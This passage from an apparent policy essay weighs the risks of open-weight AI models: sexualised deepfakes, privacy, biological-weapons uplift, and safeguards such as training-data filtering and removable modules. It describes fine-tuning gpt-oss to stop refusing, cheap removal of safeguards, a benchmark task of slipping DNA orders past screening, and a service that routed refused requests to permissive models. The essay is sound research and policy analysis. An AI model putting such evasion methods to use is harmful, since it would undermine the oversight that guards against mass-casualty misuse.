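Closed models have also been used to make sexualised images of real people. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of them from ordinary photographs of women and some children. Grok's owner, xAI, restricted the feature after a public outcry. The restriction came late, but it applied to every user of the service. No one can impose such a restriction on add-ons that people have already downloaded.

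New laws mostly target the people who make or spread the images. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In England and Wales it is now a crime even to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. The European Parliament went further in 2026 and backed a ban on AI systems that make such images.

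In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned all add-ons for generating images of real people after pressure from its payment processors. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these add-ons to Hugging Face.

### Does the exception cover tools?

An add-on file that reproduces one woman's face is itself personal data about her, because the EDPB's reasoning about an imitated voice applies equally to an imitated face. A supporter of open models can object to publishing the file without extending the privacy exception to tools in general.

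A general image model is different, because its weights are not about any particular person and most of its uses are harmless. The same is true of Fable 5.2, whose ability to recognise authors seems to come from training on a large amount of text. Withholding that ability would mean withholding most of the model. A privacy exception for every tool that can produce private information would therefore cover nearly every capable model.

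One way to draw the line is the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from, not on whether it is secret. The relevant factors are whom the information is about, what kind of information it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A patient expects a doctor to pass a test result to a specialist in confidence, but passing the same result to the patient's employer would be a breach.

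This explains several of the cases above better than a simple division into public and private. Cambridge's voter list was public and the hospital data contained no names, but matching the two moved a diagnosis out of the hospital and attached it to a name. Clearview did something similar with holiday photographs. It also explains why open release is hard to reconcile with privacy. Open release gives information to everyone without conditions, which fits the original setting only if the information was meant for everyone.

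Contextual integrity suggests judging a tool by what it mainly does. Apps that undress people in photographs and search engines for strangers' faces exist to use pictures in ways their subjects would reject, so it is reasonable to withhold or ban them. A general model can do the same things, but it mostly does other things, so it is better to punish the misuse and ask developers to train the model to refuse. The line will sometimes be hard to draw, since a seller can describe a face search engine as a way to find lost relatives.

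### When a breach serves the public

The hardest case for Nissenbaum's theory is a disclosure that breaks the rules of its setting for a good reason. In 2016 newspapers around the world published the Panama Papers, a series of stories based on 11.5 million files that an anonymous source had taken from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. Clients expect a law firm to keep their affairs secret. But the files showed how politicians and criminals had hidden money, and Iceland's prime minister resigned within days.

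Nissenbaum holds that people can criticise existing expectations by asking whether they serve the purpose of the setting and wider values such as justice. Legal confidentiality exists so that people can get honest advice, and it is hard to argue that it should also protect a politician's secret conflict of interest. This answer is plausible but leaves a lot to judgment, since the clients would surely have described the purpose of confidentiality differently.

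The journalists shared the files among several hundred reporters and published stories and basic details of the companies involved. They withheld most of the documents, which included passports and bank details. WikiLeaks and others criticised them for this. Selective publication protected bystanders and still exposed the politicians, but readers had to trust the journalists' choice of what to leave out.

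The same case shows why author identification worries people who care about open government. The source, who used the name John Doe, published a long statement explaining the leak. Today anyone could paste a statement like that into a chatbot and ask who wrote it, and the chatbot might well answer correctly if the source had also published under their real name.

### The privacy case for open weights

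Privacy is also one of the better reasons to publish model weights. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A hosted service receives all of this, whereas a model running on the user's own machine sends nothing to its developer.

A company cannot always keep its promise to delete conversations. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order included conversations that users had deleted themselves, and it stayed in force for several months. It would not have affected someone running an open model on their own computer. Running the model on a rented cloud computer gives less protection, because a court could in principle order the cloud company to hand over what it stores.

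A local model can help people stay anonymous. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI partly protects its author from identification. A whistleblower who does this with a local model doesn't have to give the original text or account details to a company that hosts one.

The drawback is that running a model locally hides abusers as well as legitimate users. Lermen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could monitor for attempts to identify anonymous people, although they doubt it would work well. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on a stalker's laptop. For now, such a model is unlikely to match the best closed models at recognising an author, so for text, open weights probably protect privacy more than they threaten it. The balance is much worse for images, because open models can already make convincing fakes of almost anyone.

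## How much an open model adds to the risk of mass-casualty attacks

Researchers disagree about whether any open model released so far is dangerous enough to fall under the mass-casualty exception. Most of the evidence concerns biology. Bengio and colleagues note that testers have paid less attention to chemical weapons.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 5% of novices can finish a procedure with the internet alone and 10% can with an AI model as well, the model doubles their chances. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds. A model could give a large uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk if an equally good open model was already available.

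Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
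5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For example, one study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people could already find such information on the internet. Their preliminary analysis found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images and little from automated searches for software flaws. For biological weapons, they thought the research was too limited to tell. They acknowledged that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits and misses dangers nobody has thought of.

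A more serious problem is that small increases in risk accumulate, as Tse and colleagues recognised. Bengio and colleagues also warn that total risk can grow substantially even if the risk each release adds looks acceptable.

A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI, for example, decides whether a danger is "net new" by comparing it with what was possible with the tools of 2021. It makes sense to use both comparisons, because comparing a model with its current rivals shows whether withholding it would achieve much, and comparing it with the tools of 2021 shows how far the danger has grown.

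### Answering questions

AI models do best on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, covers how to fix problems in virology experiments, a skill people normally learn in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, outperformed 94% of the experts who took the test.

Leading models now do so well on dual-use biology tests that many questions no longer distinguish between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are supposed to matter more for real-world risk. But SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the link between test scores and real-world risk as an open question. One reason for doubt is that experts write the test questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice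 when the answer is wrong.

### Designing and planning

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do practical work on a computer. It gave eight models three jobs: designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together, getting an order past the checks that DNA companies use to spot dangerous sequences, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot that joins the pieces. For comparison, biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience did the same jobs without AI, spending 175 hours in total.

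| Average score (maximum 1) | Designing DNA pieces | Getting past screening | Instructing a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed, 2025) | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (closed) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Both open models beat more than half of the experts on every job. The comparison probably favors the models, because only 9 to 13 experts completed each job and everyone had to write code, whereas biologists normally design DNA with a dedicated program. Liu and colleagues also tested the robot job in a real laboratory with harmless DNA. After a human assistant passed error messages back to it, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that worked in all three attempts.

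Agents may also make it easier to use specialised biological tools, which are AI models trained on biological data that can, for example, design proteins. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could begin to operate such tools, and called for separate tests of what agents can design with them. Many of these tools are open. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source.

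Studies comparing people with and without AI have given mixed results. According to Bengio and colleagues, early studies found that AI helped little or no more than the internet, but a 2025 study by Anthropic found that it helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. The early studies were small and used models that soon became outdated.

### Succeeding in a laboratory

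The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

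Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one common in gene therapy research. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) did so.

Too few people finished for this to show that AI was useless. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. At the upper end, about 17% of novices would succeed with AI, compared with 6.6% without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

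Partial progress gives a better idea of AI's effect than the number of people who finished. The team tracked 22 intermediate steps, and at 21 of them more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. In growing human cells, the AI group had a success rate of 69%, against 55% for the others, and took about six days less. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

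The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The trial could overstate the danger because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project. It could also understate the danger because AI models have improved a lot since then. Open models have largely caught up with the ones in the trial. On *ABC-Bench*, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored in roughly the same range as Claude Sonnet 4, which participants could use.

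More than half of the people without AI also learned to grow cells, a skill experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. This suggests that AI adds less risk than people feared, but that the risk without AI is higher than they thought.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can't run an eight-week trial for every version of a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that OpenAI used before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers acted as an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to become as good at biology as they could make it.

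The altered gpt-oss model scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" danger threshold. In separate tests with SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added "minimal marginal risk" to existing open models.

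Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their reassuring conclusion also depends on o3 being safe, and o3 outperformed 94% of experts in virology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gave about a 35% chance that o3, used as well as possible, had already crossed the companies' danger thresholds.

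Newer open models have made the comparison out of date. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said a recent study by her team found several open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier models. The team could also remove their safeguards cheaply. Newer models do not necessarily refuse more often. In *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, the larger gpt-oss model correctly refused 47% of hazardous biology questions, the highest rate of any open-weight model. Z.AI's newer GLM-5.2 correctly refused 33%.

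As a result, gpt-oss probably adds very little risk today. But a developer who used OpenAI's reasoning now could justify releasing a much stronger model by comparing it with Kimi or GLM, and small increases in risk accumulate this way.

### What monitoring can reveal

A provider's records can show what people actually try to do with a model, in addition to what tests show it could do for an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models, describing five cases of work that could support biological weapons development. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

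The users in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not claim they meant harm. It described the cases as evidence of what its models can do, not proof that anyone would use that ability to make a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes two of the cases. In one, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A filter blocked the request. The application called the researchers civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. In the other, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning research on bird flu. Filters blocked the scientist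 from using the most capable models, so the planning continued on weaker ones.

These cases suggest that studies of novices may miss an important part of the risk. A trained virologist already has the hands-on skill that the people in Boston lacked, and can tell when a model is wrong. AI might therefore help a few experts more than it helps many beginners.

They also show the value and limits of monitoring. Anthropic could connect messages over several weeks, investigate who had sent them, ban the accounts and warn governments. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that it could not have done this for a model running on the scientists' own computers. But the chikungunya request came through an intermediary service that automatically sent requests Claude refused to more permissive models, and the service's operator regained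 access under new identities after the ban. A closed model's safeguards are less useful when users can easily switch to a model without them, and capable open models make such alternatives easier to find.

### An estimate of expected deaths

The author of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* tried to put a number on the danger. The estimate concerns open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, in a world where closed models have good safeguards. The author thinks such open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid by "somewhat more than 0.1%", and puts Covid's death toll at about 30 million. Multiplying the two gives:

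0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

This is an average over many possible years. In nearly all of them the models would cause no pandemic, and in about one year in a thousand they would cause a terrible one.

The author's total is about 100,000 deaths a year, more than three times the 30,000 implied by a 0.1% added chance of 30 million deaths. Reaching 100,000 that way would take an added chance of about 0.33%, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". The rest may come from pandemics much worse than Covid, or from early attacks that inspire imitators. The author mentions both but doesn't show how they add up.

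Changing each input by a factor of ten in either direction gives a very wide range:

| Added chance of a pandemic each year | 3 million deaths | 30 million deaths | 300 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The estimate is therefore mainly useful for showing where people disagree. The added chance is the harder input to determine. If a competent person attempts an attack once every two years on average, a model could add 0.1% a year by raising the chance that an attempt succeeds by just 0.2 percentage points, an increase far too small for a trial like Hong and colleagues' to detect. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another doubted that many terrorists try to kill as many people as possible, because hardly anyone uses the simpler ways to cause enormous damage.

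The author concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of AI's dangers. The author thinks the direct harm, perhaps $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, would outweigh the ordinary economic benefits alone. But the author also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill about 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights would only have to reduce that toll by one part in 16,000 to save 100,000 lives.

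Such a small effect could easily be negative instead, since open weights also help more people build dangerous AI. A commenter pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which would become dangerous later. The author accepts that the benefit is uncertain and would not campaign for or against these releases. Once models can greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help, the author expects open weights to be harmful overall, but is still unsure whether campaigning against them would be a good idea.

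### Materials, skill and past failures

The main reason to think an open model adds little risk is that an attacker needs much more than advice. Guerra describes getting information from a model as "one small step" on a long path. The attacker also has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

Suppose an attack has three stages and an amateur has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A model that doubles the chance at one stage raises the total to 0.2%, while one that doubles it at every stage raises the total to 0.8%. A test of laboratory skill alone could therefore look reassuring even if the model also helped with the other stages. But if any one stage had a barrier that attackers could not get around, such as effective DNA screening, the attack would fail however good the model was.

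How much an open model adds to the risk also depends on the attacker. RAND (2026) argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, but that a state or a well-funded group can work around such barriers. An open model probably makes little difference to a state with its own weapons scientists. It could matter most to people with some training but no institutional support.

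Past bioterrorists have mostly failed, as Alexander's figure of zero deaths in the median attack suggests. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. The cult's experience shows that money and some expertise are not enough, but it is less reassuring about AI because some of the failures came from scientific mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught.

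The Belfer Center thinks the physical barriers are weakening. It lists several ways around them, including suppliers that don't screen their orders, dangerous orders split into fragments, and insiders with legitimate access.

### Results that should change minds

Researchers draw different conclusions from similar evidence. Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that existing models had already increased the risk. In August 2026 Guerra said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Both could be right, since a model can increase the risk without crossing a threshold.

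A larger version of the Boston trial, using the best open model with its safeguards removed, would give both sides a reason to reconsider. If novices with the model did no better than novices with the internet, and the confidence interval ruled out even a 50% improvement, the case for restricting similar models would be much weaker. Ruling that out would take about 1,100 people per group, assuming a 6.6% success rate without the model. Supporters of restriction should also worry less if testers repeatedly tried and failed to buy dangerous DNA from suppliers around the world.

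Opponents of restriction should change their minds if people with the open model finished several times as often as people without it, especially if the participants also had to find their own materials. A large improvement among trained biologists should worry opponents too, because that group has fewer barriers left. Opponents should also worry if an investigation found that an open model had helped a would-be attacker past a step where earlier attackers had failed, even if nobody was hurt.

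A reassuring result would soon be out of date. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so by then developers could have released open models better than any the participants had used. A developer could get a more useful result by running the trial before publishing the weights, but this would delay the release by several months.

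## Whether dangerous capabilities can be kept out of an open model

If a developer could permanently keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, it could publish the weights and still respect the mass-casualty exception. Moonshot's plan to keep top-level hacking skills out of Kimi 3.1's training data is a step in this direction. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't remove the knowledge, and people who have the weights can undo that training.

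*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them too burdensome. Steph Guerra of RAND says it is unclear whether anyone will ever build tamper-resistant safeguards. The practical questions are how hard it is to restore dangerous knowledge to a model and whether the people who could do it would still need the model's help.

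### Filtering the training data

Data filtering means removing selected material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the topic to remove, and decide which neighbouring topics to keep.
2. Screen every document in the training data, and take out those on the chosen topic.
3. Train the model on the rest, with extra harmless text to make up the difference.
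4. Test the finished model for the knowledge it should lack and for the general ability it should have kept.

If the filter let too much dangerous material into the training data, the developer may find out only by testing the model after an expensive training run, and may then have to start again.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless enough for public research. Software first searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small language model then classified the rest, which took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped this second check and removed every flagged document.

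The stricter filter removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that O'Brien's team caught 98% of the hazardous material but removed more than 8% of the training data, and that only 44% of what they flagged was hazardous. Loosening the filter keeps more of the harmless text but also lets more dangerous documents through.

### What the filtered models knew

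O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each model processed 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The standard multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology was easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

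On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still beat chance. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no clear loss outside biology.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after initial training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it soon undid one of those other methods.

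These results are impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred training steps could probably afford several thousand more. They think collecting good data would be harder, since the harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. On this view, an attacker would need expert knowledge to restore what filtering removed.

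That argument works well for a lone amateur but less well for a skilled team that publishes its altered model, so a filter has to hold up against the most capable people willing to publish one.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This matters because many models can now search the web.

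Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. Models with this protection often failed to find the answer even when it was in the text they were given. But no combination of defences held up when testers both trained the model further and gave it such text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is true if the user only needs a fact, but a beginner may need help understanding the paper or working out why an experiment failed. A model that reads well might provide that help even if it was never trained on virology.

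The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. A provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a specialist database only for trusted users.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to restore. This did not clearly help, and further training on the false documents often improved the models' scores on the real questions.

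Other developers have had less success with filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective in its gpt-oss study. The evidence reviewed in the paper suggests that filtering works best on whole fields of science, and less well on very narrow topics or on general behaviour, such as being abusive, that a model can pick up from almost any text.

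### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire article, even if only two of its sentences are dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

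The largest token-filtered model had 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". They also lost a little ability in biology but showed no detectable loss in other subjects.

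Rathi and Radford found that the strictest form of token filtering made it easier to train models to refuse questions on the filtered subject, although removing knowledge of a subject might be expected to make this harder. After the same refusal training, these models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The model with whole-document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

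### Leaving viruses out of biology models

Developers have already filtered the training data of specialised biology models, which learn from protein or genome sequences rather than ordinary text. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

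Both exclusions had the intended effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that ESM3 became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was hard to say how much the filter contributed to the poor predictions.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison with an older protein model, ESM-2. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viruses, but 99% as much on other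 proteins.

Further training on the missing data restored part of Evo 2's lost ability and nearly all of what the filtered ESM-2 models had lost, at little cost.

Filtering alone is therefore a weak safeguard for these models, especially because most of the excluded sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Filtering also makes the models less useful to vaccine designers, who need a model that performs well on viruses.

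### Modules that a developer can remove

Modular training is meant to let developers give vaccine designers the full model and everyone else a safer one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a model with a large core and several small modules, each intended to hold the knowledge of one subject. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

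During training, the software treats each batch of text according to its subject:

- For general text, it updates the core. It sometimes switches on a random module too, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
- For virology text, it runs the core and the virology module together. It always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time.
- The other modules stay off and learn nothing from that batch.

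Most virology-specific knowledge should then end up in the virology module. The developer can delete that module before publishing the weights and keep a complete copy for vetted researchers, which combines open release with managed access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

A developer using data filtering would have to train five models to offer a basic version and four others that each add one subject. Modular training produces all five in one run, with about a fifth of the computing power. The modules also work together, so the same run can provide any of the 16 possible combinations of the four modules. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had roughly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

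Modules also work better than filtering when data is mislabelled. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training text without a subject label, filtering missed all the unlabelled virology. With modules, much of this knowledge still seemed to collect in the virology module, probably because that module had already specialised in the subject and so responded most strongly to new virology text. After removal, the modular model predicted text on the missing subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

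Even 60% is far from ignorance. This is partly because any model learns grammar and common words from general text, which helps it predict a virology paper without understanding the virology. Predicting text is also a crude measure of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

The evidence on durability is more limited than for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien's team used, and they expect a larger effort to recover some of that knowledge. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

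Shilov and colleagues tested an earlier form of the idea on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia with biology as the subject to remove. The model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. Restoring the biology took about as much further training as it did after strict filtering, and seven times as much as after a standard "unlearning" method.

### Changing a finished model

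Filtering and modular training both have to start before the model exists. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Lab (2026) tried to move dangerous knowledge into removable parts of finished models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The team added new experts, trained them to take over the dangerous subject, deleted them and then suppressed the dangerous knowledge that remained.

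On Qwen3.5, this cut the score on the weapons-related biology test from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. The score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

Jin and colleagues emphasise that ordinary further training raised the biology score only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the best rival method. But the 42.8% applies when the developer does the further training before deleting the experts. People who download the model can only train what is left. When the team trained the model after deleting the experts, its score rose to 63.0%, even though the training data left out the life sciences. The method may help a developer prepare a release, but it gives much weaker protection after release.

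| Approach | What the developer removes | Cost | Loss of useful ability | Durability | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Documents on weapons-related biology | Under 1% of training compute | None clear outside biology | Withstood about 300 million tokens of further training | 6.9 billion weights |
| Filtering tokens | Words and phrases about medicine | A small fraction of training compute | Slight, in biology | Up to 13 times that of a standard unlearning method | 1.8 billion |
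| Filtering protein data | Viral proteins | Not reported | Little for other proteins, but vaccine research loses out | Low | 3 billion |
| Modular training | One module per subject | One training run instead of five for five versions | Small | Similar to filtering, in a small test | 5 billion |
| Removable experts | Experts added to a finished model | Extra training, but no new model | About 5 points on general knowledge for Qwen3.5 | Partial: 32% rose to 63% after ordinary training | 35 billion |

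The durability results are not directly comparable, because each team used different data and a different amount of further training.

### Can a model work out what it never learned?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Whether filtering would work at that size depends on two opposing trends.

Encouragingly, filtering had a bigger effect on larger models in three of these studies. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text, while a larger model goes on to learn specialised facts that it can't get from general text. Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing some families of viruses from the training data mainly hurt performance on those families, so their models were not simply working out the missing viruses from the others.

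There is less agreement about how durable the protection is. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to recover the capability, while Maiwald's team found that they needed more. The two results may not conflict, because Rathi and Radford originally trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald's team trained every model on the same amount.

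Better models need fewer clues to infer what their training data leaves out, which is discouraging for filtering. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents, as Rathi and Radford recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites other research in which models combined scattered hints into knowledge that no single document contained. It leaves open whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from data that had passed a filter. The filtering studies above provide little evidence on this because none of them used a model that could reason at length.

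A model might work out a general principle from other parts of biology, but deducing the result of an experiment that nobody has described to it is probably much harder. If the result is online, the model could find it by searching. Filtering should therefore protect best against knowledge that is both hard to deduce and hard to find, which is one argument for controlling the most dangerous datasets themselves.

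A direct test would compare two large reasoning models that differ only in whether their developer filtered one subject out of the training data. Medicine could serve as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Testers would give both models the same difficult practical problems, first with little time to reason and then with a lot, and would repeat the test with web search. The problems would have to be new so that neither model could have seen the answers.

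If the filtered model stayed far behind however long it reasoned, and behind even with search, the case for publishing filtered models would be much stronger. If it caught up by reasoning alone, filtering would not be enough for the most capable models. If it caught up only with search, whether filtering is enough would depend on how much dangerous material is online. Testers should run the comparison at several model sizes, because a gap that shrinks as models grow would be a warning even if still large in the biggest model tested.

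Training two leading models for one experiment would be very expensive. Modular training makes the experiment cheaper because a single run produces a model that testers can compare with and without its medical module. A developer could try this on a mid-sized reasoning model before deciding whether to rely on either method for virology.

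## Withholding hazardous scientific information: nuclear designs, viruses and biological data

Leaving virus data out of a model achieves little if anyone can download the same data and train the model on it, as researchers did with ESM-2 and Evo 2. Controlling access to the data would prevent this, but it means restricting what scientists publish. Governments have tried this, first with nuclear weapons and later with viruses, with mixed results.

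### Secret from the moment of creation

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike most American secrets, it is secret without an official deciding to classify it.

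The rule applies no matter who thought of the idea or where. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it covers even an undergraduate who works something out alone. In 1976 a Princeton student, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Anyone who shares Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States commits a crime. The government can also ask a court to stop a publication in advance.

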